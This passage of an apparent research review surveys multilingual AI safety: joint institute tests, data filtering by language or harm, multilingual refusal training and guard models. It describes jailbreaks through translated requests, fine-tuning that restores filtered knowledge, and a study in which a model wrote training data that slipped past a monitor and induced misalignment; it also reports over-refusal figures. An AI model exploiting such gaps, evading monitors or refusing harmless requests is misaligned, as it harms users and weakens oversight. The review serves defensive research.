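The multi-country test is one of a series by an international network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that evaluate AI models. Institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore led the first exercise, described in Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). According to Korea AISI, the South Korean institute, that exercise tested Llama 3.1 405B on mathematics, reading and multilingual knowledge. These tests measure ability, which is the second step of the procedure.

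The second exercise tested safety in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts. Of these, 400 came from MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces AI benchmarks, and covered privacy, intellectual property, and violent and non-violent crime. Another 251 were attempts to make the model ignore its instructions, and the remaining 48 concerned private or sensitive information. Some prompts were harmless. The exercise used only part of the set for some languages, including Cantonese.

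The two models were Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, both from 2024. People judged an answer acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable harm. On average, 85.1% of answers from one model and 73.7% from the other were acceptable, and every language was within about 10 to 15 percentage points of English. The models did worst on attempts to override their instructions. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of these attempts. Both models handled privacy worse in English than in some of the other languages.

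One of the two models officially supported only English, so this could have been a direct test of whether declared scope matters, but Vij and colleagues call the models A and B and don't reveal which is which. They also ran the test only once in each language, and few people checked each run. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the network's third exercise moved on to AI agents and covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity.

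Some testers look for local problems directly. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages Evaluation Report* mentions a late-2024 challenge in which more than 350 people from nine countries tested four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, lists the languages used to test harmful and harmless requests: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The requests cover 16 policy areas, and Anthropic ran them without the extra filters that protect the public product. The model responded safely to 94.67% of harmful requests when it had no standing instructions, and to 99.53% with the instructions used on Anthropic's own website. It refused none of the harmless requests without the instructions and 0.34% with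 them.

Anthropic rightly reports both kinds of error, but it combines the seven languages into one figure. If each language had equal weight, an overall unsafe rate of 5.33% could mean 5.33% in every language, or 0% in six and about 37% in the seventh. Anthropic attributes much of the shortfall relative to its previous model to answers about illegal drugs, so such a large gap between languages is unlikely, but readers can't rule out a smaller one.

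The seven languages tested all have many speakers and plenty of text online, so the tests also leave out the languages most likely to cause trouble. The system card describes Claude as multilingual, without limiting it to those seven, and reports that answer quality varies by language. It also gives results on GMMLU, a general knowledge test in many languages, and MILU, which covers several Indian languages, but Hindi is the only Indian language in the safety tests. Anthropic could use the GMMLU and MILU results to choose more languages for the safety tests, which is the third step of the procedure. The company has since released a newer version, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

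Anthropic's seven-language tests are part of its "standard set of safety evaluations", which check whether the model follows the company's usage policy. Anthropic doesn't present them as a legal requirement. According to the system card, a separate compliance framework for systemic risks, meaning the most serious and widespread ones, covers the company's duties under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The joint exercise isn't binding either. Vij and colleagues suggest that developers add test data in the languages of the countries where they offer their models, "especially for languages that the models officially support". The suggestion is weaker for unsupported languages, which developers are least likely to have checked.

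## Filtering the pretraining data

A developer who can't test a model in dozens of unsupported languages could try to stop it from learning them by removing text in those languages before pretraining. Researchers who write about filtering data for safety usually mean removing documents that teach dangerous skills, such as how to make biological weapons. That protects against a different risk, though both kinds of filtering rely on classifiers.

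### Filtering by scope and filtering by harm

Filtering by scope removes whole languages, formats or subjects that the model isn't intended for, including harmless content, while filtering by harm removes only dangerous content, in every language. The table shows what each would do for a model intended only for English.

| Text in the training data | Filter by scope | Filter by harm |
|---|---|---|
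| Ordinary English | Keeps | Keeps |
| Dangerous English | Keeps | Removes |
| Ordinary Swahili | Removes | Keeps |
| Dangerous Swahili | Removes | Removes, if it works in Swahili |

A scope filter that removes Swahili text still leaves the model with all the dangerous knowledge it learned from English text, which an attacker can try to extract with role play or any other jailbreak that works in English. If a harm filter is used instead, the model still understands Swahili, and a translated request may get past its refusals as easily as before, but the model has less dangerous knowledge to reveal.

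The next table compares the two filters by risk, measured as *c* × *q* (compliance times answer quality), starting from the same invented figures as the earlier example. The assumptions are that the scope filter cuts answer quality to 0.05 in both of the other languages, that the harm filter halves quality in every language, and that neither filter changes how often the model complies.

| Language of the request | Risk with no filter | Risk with a scope filter | Risk with a harm filter |
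|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.0045 |
| A medium-resource language | 0.21 | 0.015 | 0.105 |
| A very rare language | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The scope filter does better here only because it removes nearly everything. Suppose enough text gets through to leave answer quality at 0.3 in the medium-resource language. Suppose also that the model, having seen less of the language, recognizes harmful requests less often and complies with 60% of them instead of 30%. The risk is then 0.18, not much below the original 0.21.

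Harm filters work against harms that depend on specialist knowledge, but a model can write a threat or a false rumour without training on specialist documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better against broad areas of knowledge than against narrower behaviours.

Developers don't always filter out weapons knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information from the pretraining data, but leaves filters for specific harms to future work.

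### Why a harm filter can miss other languages

A harm filter can remove only the content it detects. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage filter for hazardous biology. They had a language model read 24,453 biology documents and list key terms. The first stage searches each training document for those terms and keeps any document with fewer than two of them. The second stage sends the remaining documents to a classifier, which assesses whether the content is actually hazardous. The keyword search takes little enough compute to run on the whole collection, and it cleared more than 90% of the documents without the classifier.

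If the list is in English, a document in Bengali or Russian could cover the same material without containing two of the terms. The first stage would then keep it without passing it to the classifier. Documents in languages such as Spanish would get through less often, because many scientific words are similar to the English ones and the Latin names of organisms are the same. This follows from how the filter works, but O'Brien and colleagues did not test it on other languages.

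A gap of this kind would also weaken the filter's protection in English. For example, if a collection contained 10,000 dangerous documents in English and 500 in another language, and the filter caught 98% of the English ones and 20% of the others, 200 would remain in English and 400 in the other language. Because knowledge transfers between languages, the model might use what it learned from those 400 to answer a question in English. For a developer with an English-only harm filter, this is a decent argument for adding a scope filter, which would remove most of the 400.

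The alternative is a classifier that works in many languages. Developers would have to test it on real documents in each language, because a good score on artificial examples can be misleading. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic compared six ways of detecting documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best on documents written by a language model, with an F1 score of 0.96 out of 1. But when the researchers added it as a second check on a smaller classifier and filtered real training data, the resulting model had slightly more knowledge of weapons than a model trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that the real documents differed too much from the artificial ones. Documents in other languages could differ even more.

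### Removing weapons-related knowledge

Chen and colleagues had more success with the smaller classifier alone. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of examples. They then tested both on WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to weapons. The filter lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the share of above-chance performance that remained was

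$$\frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67$$

Chen and colleagues therefore report a reduction of 33%. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly. The drop on WMDP is larger than the margins of error, but the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points better than guessing, so the experiment provides little evidence about models that know the subject well.

O'Brien and colleagues trained somewhat more knowledgeable models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion tokens were general web text, and the last 50 billion contained more scientific and instructional material. They left one model's data unfiltered. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the keyword search flagged, or 8.42% of the documents in the first part and 9.36% in the second. The weak filter used the classifier only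 in the second part and removed 4.96% of the documents there. The two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

The researchers also had to fix the biology questions in WMDP, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so a model can do well without any knowledge of biology. They dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In a separate test with 1,076 questions, they hid the options from the model and measured the probability it assigned to each one. The filtered models scored at about chance on this test. On the multiple-choice version, they scored above chance but below the unfiltered model. The researchers saw no loss in general knowledge or common-sense reasoning.

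### Whether the knowledge comes back

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it on the material that was filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 305 million tokens of biology text, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by methods applied after pretraining. Those later methods may suppress a behaviour but leave the knowledge behind it intact, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally.

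Harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, but training the filtered models on ordinary Wikipedia text did not increase their knowledge of hazardous biology. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute how much the filter protects against deliberate fine-tuning in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. Under different conditions, they found that the filtered model nearly matched the unfiltered one on the training questions and reached 54% on new questions, compared with 60% for the unfiltered model.

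An attacker can also put the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. The researchers point out that if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it too, so the model may not add much. It may add more if the person needs help understanding what they find.

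This limit is more serious for filters that remove formats than for those that remove languages. A capable model can learn a code from a short explanation in the prompt, as happened in Huang and colleagues' experiments, but a language is harder to teach this way.

Fine-tuning can add a language too, as Upadhayay and Behzadan did with Newari. But an attacker who can fine-tune a model could more easily train away its refusals in English than teach it Swahili. The more realistic problem is that a company adds Swahili for its customers and assumes the model will refuse harmful requests in that language. If the original developer had removed Swahili from the pretraining data, the model would have even less basis for recognizing those requests.

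### Filtering words instead of documents

Most filters keep or discard whole documents, so they leave a foreign phrase in an English article and a dangerous paragraph in a harmless one. A model can learn from many such fragments combined. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from English documents that only occasionally quoted a French sentence.

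In their own experiments, they removed medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. They trained a small classifier to label each token as medical or not from its context, because a word like "virus" can mean different things in articles on medicine and computer security. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model was not trained to predict them. In another, a placeholder replaced them.

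Rathi and Radford compared filters by calculating how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, matching a model trained with medical tokens replaced took less than 1/7,000 of that model's training compute, while matching one trained with whole documents removed took about 1/30. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model in science and other subjects, apart from a slight loss in biology.

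The same approach might work for languages, though Rathi and Radford did not try it. A filter that labels tokens could remove a French quotation from an English article and keep the rest, which a document filter can't do. But it would also remove foreign names, quotations and loanwords that an English speaker might well ask about.

### Removing a language from a bilingual model

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, did remove a language. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on simple short stories in English and in Spanish translation, and then tried to leave it with English only. They compared ordinary filtering with a method that they call selective gradient masking, which collects the unwanted knowledge in one part of the model and then deletes that part. It works as follows:

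1. Reserve a small part of the model for Spanish. Here this was one of 32 attention heads (the units that pass information between words) and 64 of 2,048 feed-forward units in each block of the model.
2. When the training text carries a Spanish label, update only the reserved part.
3. When the text carries an English label, switch the reserved part off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without it.
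4. When the text has no label, train the whole model as usual.
5. After training, set the reserved part to zero.

Gradient masking is worth the extra work because labels are never perfect. The researchers left some of the Spanish text unlabelled to imitate the mistakes of a faulty language classifier. With ordinary filtering, even a little unlabelled Spanish let the model quickly recover its ability to predict Spanish. The ability recovered much more slowly with gradient masking, apparently because the unlabelled Spanish mostly updated the part of the model that already handled Spanish.

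In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. The finished model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. The researchers call the ratio leakage:

$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.007$$

For ordinary filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns from everything the filter misses. Leakage from gradient masking also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Masking made the model's English somewhat worse, about as good as that of a model four fifths of the way through training on 99% filtered data.

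One percent of the Spanish in this experiment is about 7 million tokens. By comparison, Olmo 3's English filter may have let through roughly 10 billion tokens of non-English text, though spread across many languages and a far larger collection.

Shilov and colleagues also removed a subject, in their case biology, from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. A weak filter discarded only the articles labelled as biology. A strict one also discarded medicine, chemistry and environmental science, since articles on those subjects contain some biology. The strict filter removed more of the model's knowledge of biology, but also much of its knowledge of the neighbouring subjects. Gradient masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did, and better at the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. It slowed training on general knowledge by about 5%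 to 6%. When the researchers then fine-tuned the models on biology, the masked model and the strictly filtered one each took 92 million tokens to match an unfiltered model.

### Whether removing languages reduces jailbreaks

Shilov and colleagues measured how well their models predicted Spanish, and the models were far too small to follow or refuse instructions. No published study appears to have removed off-scope languages from the pretraining data and then measured jailbreak rates. The central claim for filtering by scope, that it makes a model harder to jailbreak, therefore has not been tested directly.

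Indirect evidence is discouraging for the usual filters. Despite the English filter on its web data, Olmo 3.1 32B gave more unsafe answers to translated requests than any other model in the main MSafeTemp comparison. The comparison can't show how Olmo would have done without the filter, and it might have done worse. But the problem clearly remains when the filter leaves enough of a language for the model to understand requests and the safety training is mostly in English.

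A proper experiment looks feasible, since Rathi and Radford's models with 1.8 billion parameters were large enough to learn to refuse. Researchers could train several models of about that size with Spanish and several without, teach them all to refuse using only English examples, and send them the same harmful requests in both languages. They should also include a few models with 1% or 5% of the Spanish left in, because a real filter would miss some. If refusals depend on understanding a language well, these models might comply most often.

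### Leaks and larger models

Researchers disagree about whether filters become more or less useful as models grow. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning in which the number of poisoned documents needed to change a model stayed roughly the same at every model size. If so, a larger model trained on more data needs a more accurate filter, because a fixed error rate lets through more documents as the dataset grows. Rathi and Radford found the opposite for medical knowledge. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as model size increased from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

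The two findings may both be right. An unfiltered model improves at medicine as it grows, so a filtered one can fall further behind even while learning a little more. An attacker cares about what the filtered model can do, not how it compares with an unfiltered one. Rathi and Radford themselves warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through, and they call for tests beyond 7 billion parameters. There is already reason to worry about this with languages, since Enevoldsen and colleagues found that larger models cope better than smaller ones with languages that have little text.

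Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels and found that small increases in error did a lot of damage when the filter was accurate, but made less difference when it was already poor. Their best classifier still disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. A developer can compensate for errors by removing anything even slightly suspicious. This worked in their experiments, especially for larger models, which could learn what they needed from the remaining harmless text, but it made the models somewhat worse at everything.

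Deliberate evasion is harder to deal with than honest mistakes. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model write fine-tuning data that passed a monitor like those Anthropic uses and still made a small model misaligned.

### Who loses from a filter

Filtering a language out of the pretraining data would give its speakers worse answers to their ordinary questions. Bengali alone has hundreds of millions of speakers. Many of them would use the model even if its developer intended it only for English, through apps whose makers gave no thought to language.

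It would also be harder for anyone else to restore the language. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on a subject after pretraining may work less well than including it from the start. Their method avoids this problem because a single training run produces two models, one from before the reserved part is deleted and one from after. The developer could give the complete version to trusted users. Rathi and Radford suggest a similar arrangement for filtered models. This makes sense for virology, where a hospital can explain why it needs the complete version, but it would be strange to make people prove they can be trusted before they can write in Swahili.

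Scope filters also discard some English. Blevins and Zettlemoyer found that language classifiers sometimes mistake dialect for a foreign language, so a developer who makes the filter stricter to catch more Swahili will also lose more English from people who write in dialect.

Harm filters can discard more harmless documents than hazardous ones. Shilov and colleagues put the recall of O'Brien and colleagues' filter at 98% and its precision at 44%. At those rates, the filter would catch 98 of every 100 hazardous documents and discard about 125 harmless ones. The true proportion of harmless documents among those discarded was probably higher. The strong filter removed 8.42% of the first-stage documents, and if 44% of those had been hazardous, nearly 4% of ordinary web text would be about hazardous biology, which is hard to believe. Much of the discarded text must have been on subjects such as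 medicine and public health.

O'Brien and colleagues also list cultural bias among the known problems with filters. A keyword list can't distinguish a slur from the same word used with pride by the group it refers to. The moderation systems in Sabadin and colleagues' study often failed to make this distinction too. If a filter removes such text, the model learns less about how that group writes. The loss could be greater in a language with few documents online, where a handful of health leaflets might be a noticeable share of the available text.

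Developers can reduce these drawbacks by checking documents more carefully before discarding them. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier roughly halved the number of documents removed from the last part of training. Filtering individual tokens also keeps the harmless parts of documents that contain some harmful text. But both methods need reliable labels, which are hardest to get in the languages where mistakes do the most damage.

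### Whether some toxic data helps

Removing harmful text could also make later safety training less effective, if a model has to know what abuse looks like to avoid it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, using models of about 1 billion parameters. They kept the amount of clean web text constant and varied how much they added from 4chan, an anonymous forum with much abusive content, so that its posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data. They trained two models at each level.

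More 4chan data generally made the untreated models more toxic, but it also made their toxicity easier to remove. The table gives scores on Toxigen, a set of prompts about minority groups, where 0 is best and 100 is worst. Steering means shifting the model's activations away from toxicity while it writes.

| Pretraining data | No treatment | Weak steering | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 41.4 | 36.3 | 38.9 |
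| 10% from 4chan | 49.5 | 16.3 | 27.5 |

Li and colleagues think a model trained on more examples of toxicity represents it more distinctly, so developers can suppress it without disturbing much else. In support of this, they found that simple classifiers reading the models' activations recognized toxic text better in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the clean one. The benefit of steering peaked at about 10% 4chan data and then shrank. Toxic data helped supervised fine-tuning much less, lowering the score only from 39.3 for the clean model to 37.6.

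The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker. The researchers attacked the models with 200 harmful requests, using software that searches for text that makes a model comply. Without steering, the attack succeeded 80% of the time on the clean model and 82% on the model trained with 10% toxic data. With strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5%. That 7.5-point difference is about one and a half standard errors with 200 requests, so it could be due to chance. Strong steering also damaged the toxic-data model's general ability to predict text more than the clean model's, and that alone could make it give fewer harmful answers.

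O'Brien and colleagues similarly found that models from another project that had filtered out toxic and harmful content did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The researchers suggest that the argument for keeping bad data applies to tendencies that don't require precise knowledge, such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests, because a model can pick these up from all kinds of text. Scientific facts come from a small number of documents, so removing those documents can work. This hypothesis fits both sets of results. If it is right, developers should filter weapons knowledge more aggressively than insults.

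Rathi and Radford tested whether a model can still learn to refuse questions about a subject that was filtered out of its training data. They trained models to decline medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model whose medical tokens they had replaced refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the first model learned to separate familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is easier than judging whether something is toxic. Consistent with this, the filtered models had trouble telling one medical field from another.

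If languages behave the same way, a model that has seen almost no Swahili could probably learn to refuse everything in Swahili, but it would be much less likely to learn which Swahili requests are harmful.

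## Extending safety training and guard models to more languages

A developer can also leave the Swahili in the training data and teach the model to refuse harmful requests in it. The model then stays useful to Swahili speakers, and its safety training covers more of the languages it has learned. The main obstacle is collecting the data, because hiring native speakers to write harmful requests and good answers in dozens of languages is slow and expensive.

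In 2023, Deng and colleagues introduced Self-Defence, a method in which the model generates its own fine-tuning data. They started with 50 English question-and-answer pairs, 15 on unsafe requests and 35 on ordinary ones. Translations into nine other languages brought the total to 500 examples. Fine-tuning ChatGPT on these examples reduced its average rate of unsafe answers outside English on MultiJail from 10.2% to 4.0%. When a malicious instruction was added to each request, the rate fell only from 80.9% to 60.0%.

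The researchers also found that a larger share of unsafe examples made the model safer but worse at harmless reasoning questions, possibly because most of the safe answers were short refusals with little explanation. They tested only languages in the training data, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit would extend to other languages.

### Training data from templates

The MSafeTemp project used the same idea on a much larger scale. *How I Aligned Your Model* describes how its developers turned 2,000 harmful English requests into training data in 44 languages, using the same template method as for the test set. Three wordings per language and up to five sets of harmful terms for each wording allow for as many as

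$$2{,}000 \times 44 \times 3 \times 5 = 1.32\ \text{million harmful prompts}$$

The training data also includes harmless variants. If a sentence pattern appeared only in harmful requests, a model could learn to refuse the pattern itself. When the pattern appears in both harmful and harmless requests, the model has to use the terms that differ to decide whether to refuse.

Gemma 4 31B wrote the refusals and the helpful answers. The researchers fine-tuned several models on a mixture weighted 73.5% general instructions, 10.5% harmful prompts, and 16% harmless prompts from the safety data. They then applied DPO to answers from the fine-tuned model. For Apertus 8B, 91% of the preference pairs came from harmless prompts and favored a helpful answer over a refusal, so this stage mainly trained the model against over-refusal.

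The table shows the results, in percent, for four chat models before and after both stages. GSM8K is a set of school math problems in English.

| Model | Unsafe answers outside English (HarmBench) | Harmless requests refused, English | Harmless requests refused, other languages | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 → 2.0 | 6.4 → 5.8 | 4.5 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 68.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 → 2.9 | 10.3 → 10.1 | 2.7 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 76.2 |
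| Apertus 8B | 10.3 → 1.4 | 20.8 → 6.2 | 10.3 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3 → 1.3 | 33.0 → 7.7 | 23.2 → 6.0 | 80.2 → 72.4 |

All four models became safer, and the finding does not depend on one judge. On a sample of Llama's answers, the original judge measured a fall of 13.7 points, and two others measured falls of 10.7 and 17.0 points.

Over-refusal fell in both Apertus models but rose sharply in Olmo in languages other than English. Olmo refused 0.3% of harmless requests in Swahili before the training and 45.1% afterwards. Human reviewers often disagreed with the "harmless" label, so some of these requests may not be harmless, but this can't explain why Olmo's rate in English stayed at about 10%. Olmo seems to have learned to refuse requests in Swahili without learning to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones very well.

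Llama's refusal rate hardly changed on this test, but it rose from 4.6% to 24.8% on OR-Bench, an English test of over-refusal. The researchers' judge classified about a fifth of the OR-Bench prompts as harmful, so many of those refusals may have been correct.

All four models also got worse at math. The researchers suspect that the general instruction data caused this, and the refusals are probably not the main cause. When the researchers trained base models on the safety data alone, the math score rose from 75.4 to 80.8 for Olmo and barely changed for Llama, although it fell by 5 points for Apertus 8B. If the general instruction data is at fault, a developer who adds multilingual safety data to its own training mixture could avoid much of the loss. An outside company that retrains a finished chat model without access to the original mixture would find this harder.

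### Languages absent from the training data

Sixteen of the 60 test languages were not in the training data. Results in these languages matter most for off-scope data, because developers can't write safety examples for a language they don't know the model has learned. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers before and after training.

| Model | 43 trained languages | 16 untrained languages |
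|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 → 2.0 | 16.0 → 2.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3 → 2.8 | 15.1 → 3.3 |
| Apertus 8B | 10.2 → 1.1 | 11.0 → 2.3 |

The untrained languages improved almost as much as the trained ones. Some, such as Bosnian, have close relatives in the training data (Croatian and Serbian). Basque and Georgian do not, yet Llama's rate fell from 29.2% to 1.5% in Basque and from 21.3% to 2.2% in Georgian. Its over-refusal rose a little more in the untrained languages, from an average of 4.0% to 6.8%, while staying just under 5% in the trained ones.

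The averages hide some failures. Apertus 8B improved only from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu and from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa, neither of which was in the training data. Olmo's rate in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1% even though the training data included Amharic, and it refused no harmless requests in that language after training. One possible explanation is that the helpful examples taught Olmo to write better Amharic, while the refusals had little effect. That would move Amharic towards the predicted peak in risk.

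Training in several languages also seems more reliable than training in English alone. *MULBERE* (Dunca, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that trains a model to refuse even when its activations are altered to push it towards harmful answers. On Llama 2 7B, English-only training lowered the attack success rate in Arabic and Greek but raised it from 4.5% to 6.1% in Spanish and from 5.5% to 6.9% in Mandarin. The best six-language version lowered the rate to 2.8% in Spanish and 2.0% in Mandarin, although Mandarin was not one of the six. The model is old and the rates were already low, so changes of one or two points are weak evidence.

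### Training without answers in the target language

Another approach uses the model's own behaviour in English as the standard for other languages. *MPO* (2025) does this with the reward gap, which measures how strongly the model favours a safe answer over an unsafe one. Training brings the gap in other languages, such as Bengali, closer to the gap in English. The method still requires a safe and an unsafe answer in each language.

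Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, need only the requests. Their method works as follows:

1. Take a harmful request that is available in English and Bengali.
2. Give one copy of the model, called the student, only the Bengali request.
3. Give another copy, called the teacher, both versions, and instruct it to reason in English and answer in Bengali.
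4. Have either copy write an answer. The student writes it in the "on-policy" version of the method and the teacher in the "off-policy" version.
5. At each token of the answer, compare the probabilities that the two copies assign to the next token, and adjust the student to match the teacher more closely. The teacher does not change.

Some tokens matter more than others, because a refusal often depends on a few words near the start. The method therefore weights each token by

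$$w_t = (1 - H_t)\,\big(1 - p_{\text{student}}(y_t^*)\big)$$

where *H* is the teacher's uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1, and *y*\* is the token the teacher considers most likely. Suppose the teacher is almost certain that the next word is "cannot" (*H* = 0.1), but the student gives that word a probability of only 0.2. The weight is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. For a routine word with *H* = 0.5, to which the student gives a probability of 0.6, the weight is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. Training concentrates on the places where the student is about to depart from a confident refusal.

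Qin and colleagues trained models on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and tested them on MultiJail in ten languages. Swahili was not in the training data. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Training method | Llama 3 8B: average | Llama 3 8B: Swahili | Qwen3 8B: average | Qwen3 8B: Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2 | 69.5 | 21.7 | 94.9 |
| SFT | 8.5 | 50.8 | 17.1 | 96.2 |
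| DPO | 8.4 | 53.3 | 19.5 | 94.9 |
| MPO | 11.8 | 14.9 | 12.4 | 72.4 |
| Self-distillation, off-policy | 2.9 | 6.0 | 9.9 | 63.8 |
| Self-distillation, on-policy | 2.0 | 4.1 | 10.0 | 67.6 |

On-policy self-distillation worked far better than supervised fine-tuning for Llama. Supervised fine-tuning also cut the model's score on a multilingual knowledge test from 48.2 to 17.7, while self-distillation left it unchanged. The test doesn't measure over-refusal, so a model could keep its score and still refuse too many harmless requests.

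The method saves the cost of writing answers, which Qin and colleagues put at $1,200 for the preference pairs used by methods such as DPO and MPO. Training takes longer, at 2.1 hours per pass through the data compared with 1.35 for DPO. The method also needs accurate translations of the requests and a teacher model that already refuses well in English, since one that complies would pass on that behavior.

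MPO's benefit is less certain. *How I Aligned Your Model* reports a MultiJail test of a public version of Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had trained with MPO. That version gave unsafe answers to 3.9% of non-English requests, compared with 3.3% for the original model. The original model's low rate left little room for improvement, but the test showed no sign of a gain.

### Why Qwen3 seems to fail in Swahili

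About 95% of attacks in Swahili appear to succeed against Qwen3 8B, both before and after ordinary safety training. Most of this figure probably comes from how Qin and colleagues count successes. Their judge, GPT-4o, labels each answer safe, unsafe or invalid (garbled or irrelevant). They count both unsafe and invalid answers as successful attacks, whereas Deng and colleagues counted only unsafe ones.

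After off-policy self-distillation, the rate in Swahili was 63.8%, made up of 6.7% unsafe answers and 57.1% invalid ones. Qin and colleagues give this breakdown only for self-distillation, so the share of unsafe answers before training is unknown. The drop from 94.9% to 63.8% could mean fewer unsafe answers, fewer invalid ones, or both.

Another study supports the view that garbled answers inflate the figures. Yang and colleagues tested the older Qwen2.5 7B on the same benchmark and reported an attack success rate of 56% in Swahili, while Qin and colleagues reported 99%. Different judges may explain part of this 43-point gap, but a gap that large would make sense if many of the answers were unusable.

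Poor Swahili also affects what the model understands. In one published example, Qwen3 mistook a request about sexual exploitation for a question about wedding costs, both before training and after DPO, and then kept repeating the same few Swahili words. After self-distillation, its English reasoning identified the request as harmful, but its Swahili answer was still incoherent. Qin and colleagues label the earlier reasoning unsafe, though it looks more like a misunderstanding.

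Some of Qwen3's Swahili answers might still be harmful, since it solved 31% of school math problems in Swahili before training. But the 95% figure is not evidence that ordinary safety training leaves Qwen3 complying with nearly every harmful request. A developer who relied on that figure might train the model to refuse more when it mainly needs better Swahili.

### Guard models in many languages

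A developer can retrain a guard model without changing the chatbot, but the guard has to work in the language of the text it checks. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) lists F1 scores for several guards on chatbot responses from PolyGuardPrompts, a test in 17 languages.

| Guard model | English | Arabic | All 17 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 74.5 | 44.4 | 63.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 69.7 | 62.6 | 65.8 |
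| Llama Guard 4 12B | 66.4 | 46.8 | 53.4 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 77.7 | 77.2 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B (strict) | 79.3 | 78.6 | 78.1 |

WildGuard scored 30 points lower in Arabic than in English, and Llama Guard 4 scored about 20 points lower. The two guards built for many languages each dropped by less than one point.

A guard that reads fewer languages than the chatbot is likely to be weakest where the chatbot's own refusals are weakest. If the chatbot complies with a share *c* of harmful requests, and the guard catches a share *s* of the resulting answers, the share that gets through is

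$$c \times (1 - s)$$

Suppose a chatbot complies with 2% of harmful requests in English and 20% in Swahili, and a guard model catches 90% of the harmful answers in English and 40% in Swahili. Then 0.2% of harmful requests get a harmful answer past the guard in English and 12% do in Swahili. The failure rate in Swahili is 10 times the English rate for the chatbot alone and 60 times for the chatbot and guard together.

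Developers can claim that a guard supports many more languages than anyone has tested. PolyGuard supports 17 languages, all covered by its test, PolyGuardPrompts, but Qwen3Guard's list has 119. PolyGuardPrompts consists of 1,709 conversations, each in the same 17 languages (*HaloGuard 2.0*, 2026), including Arabic, Czech, Hindi, Korean and Polish (*HaloGuard 1.0*). The test therefore omits at least 102 of the languages on Qwen3Guard's list, including most of the rare ones.

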